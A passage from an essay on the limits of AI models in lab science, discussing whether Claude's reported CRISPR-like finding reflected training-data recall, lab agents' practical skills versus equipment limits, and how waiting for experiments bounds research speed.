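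If Claude had learned of the system in training, its success was partly recall, and the case is weak evidence about whether broad knowledge can replace specialist work. If it had not, Claude found a pattern in existing data that most specialists had missed. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its exact prompts and the agents' full records, so that outsiders could check whether the agents found the repeats step by step or looked for them from the start. Another laboratory could rerun the search with an open model whose training data is public.

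The search was only the beginning of the work. A geneticist quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* called the results interesting but preliminary, because they don't demonstrate gene editing. Searching the database can't show what the system does inside a living cell, so somebody has to test it there.

### Craft, hands and waiting

A model in a laboratory may lack practical knowledge of lab work, which is a knowledge bottleneck in the model. It may also have no means of doing the physical work, and experiments take time to finish, but neither of these is a knowledge bottleneck.

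Practice may relieve that bottleneck. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that stores lessons from its own physical experiments and uses them later, without changing the model's parameters. The agent still relies on skills and safety rules that people designed, which may not cover unfamiliar operations.

Equipment limits can be mistaken for a lack of practical skill. In OpenAI's study with Red Queen Bio, a robot carried out two of the protocols that human scientists had also used. The relative improvement was nearly the same, 2.1-fold for the robot compared with 2.4-fold for the humans, but the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria. The company suggests that the robot needs more precise liquid handling and better temperature control, which are equipment problems, and that it also missed some nuances of handling cells. Having an experienced biologist steer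 the robot would help separate equipment problems from missing skill, as teleoperation does for household robots.

Waiting for results limits how fast any researcher can work, however intelligent. Suppose one round of an experiment takes ten days: three to design it and analyse the results, one to do the bench work, and six for the cells to grow. Ten rounds take 100 days. A model that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 70 days. Adding a robot that did the bench work instantly would cut it to 60 days, the time the cells need to grow.

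Better thinking can still save time by making each round more informative. If the model needed only five rounds of well-chosen experiments instead of ten, the work would take 30 days. Running many experiments at once, as Ginkgo's robots did, also helps, but only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

Waiting for a physical or biological process is only sometimes the main delay. Ginkgo's mixtures usually took about 20 hours to react, so six rounds of reactions would have taken five days if all the mixtures in each round had run together, but the project took six months. Most of that time must have been spent waiting for machines, preparing experiments, analysing results and improving the process, all of which better automation could speed up. In a study of whether a drug extends the lives of mice, by contrast, most of the time is spent waiting for the mice to age.

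Slow experiments can keep a field short of data for decades, but they don't explain why a model does worse than a scientist in that field today, because neither knows the results of experiments that nobody has run.
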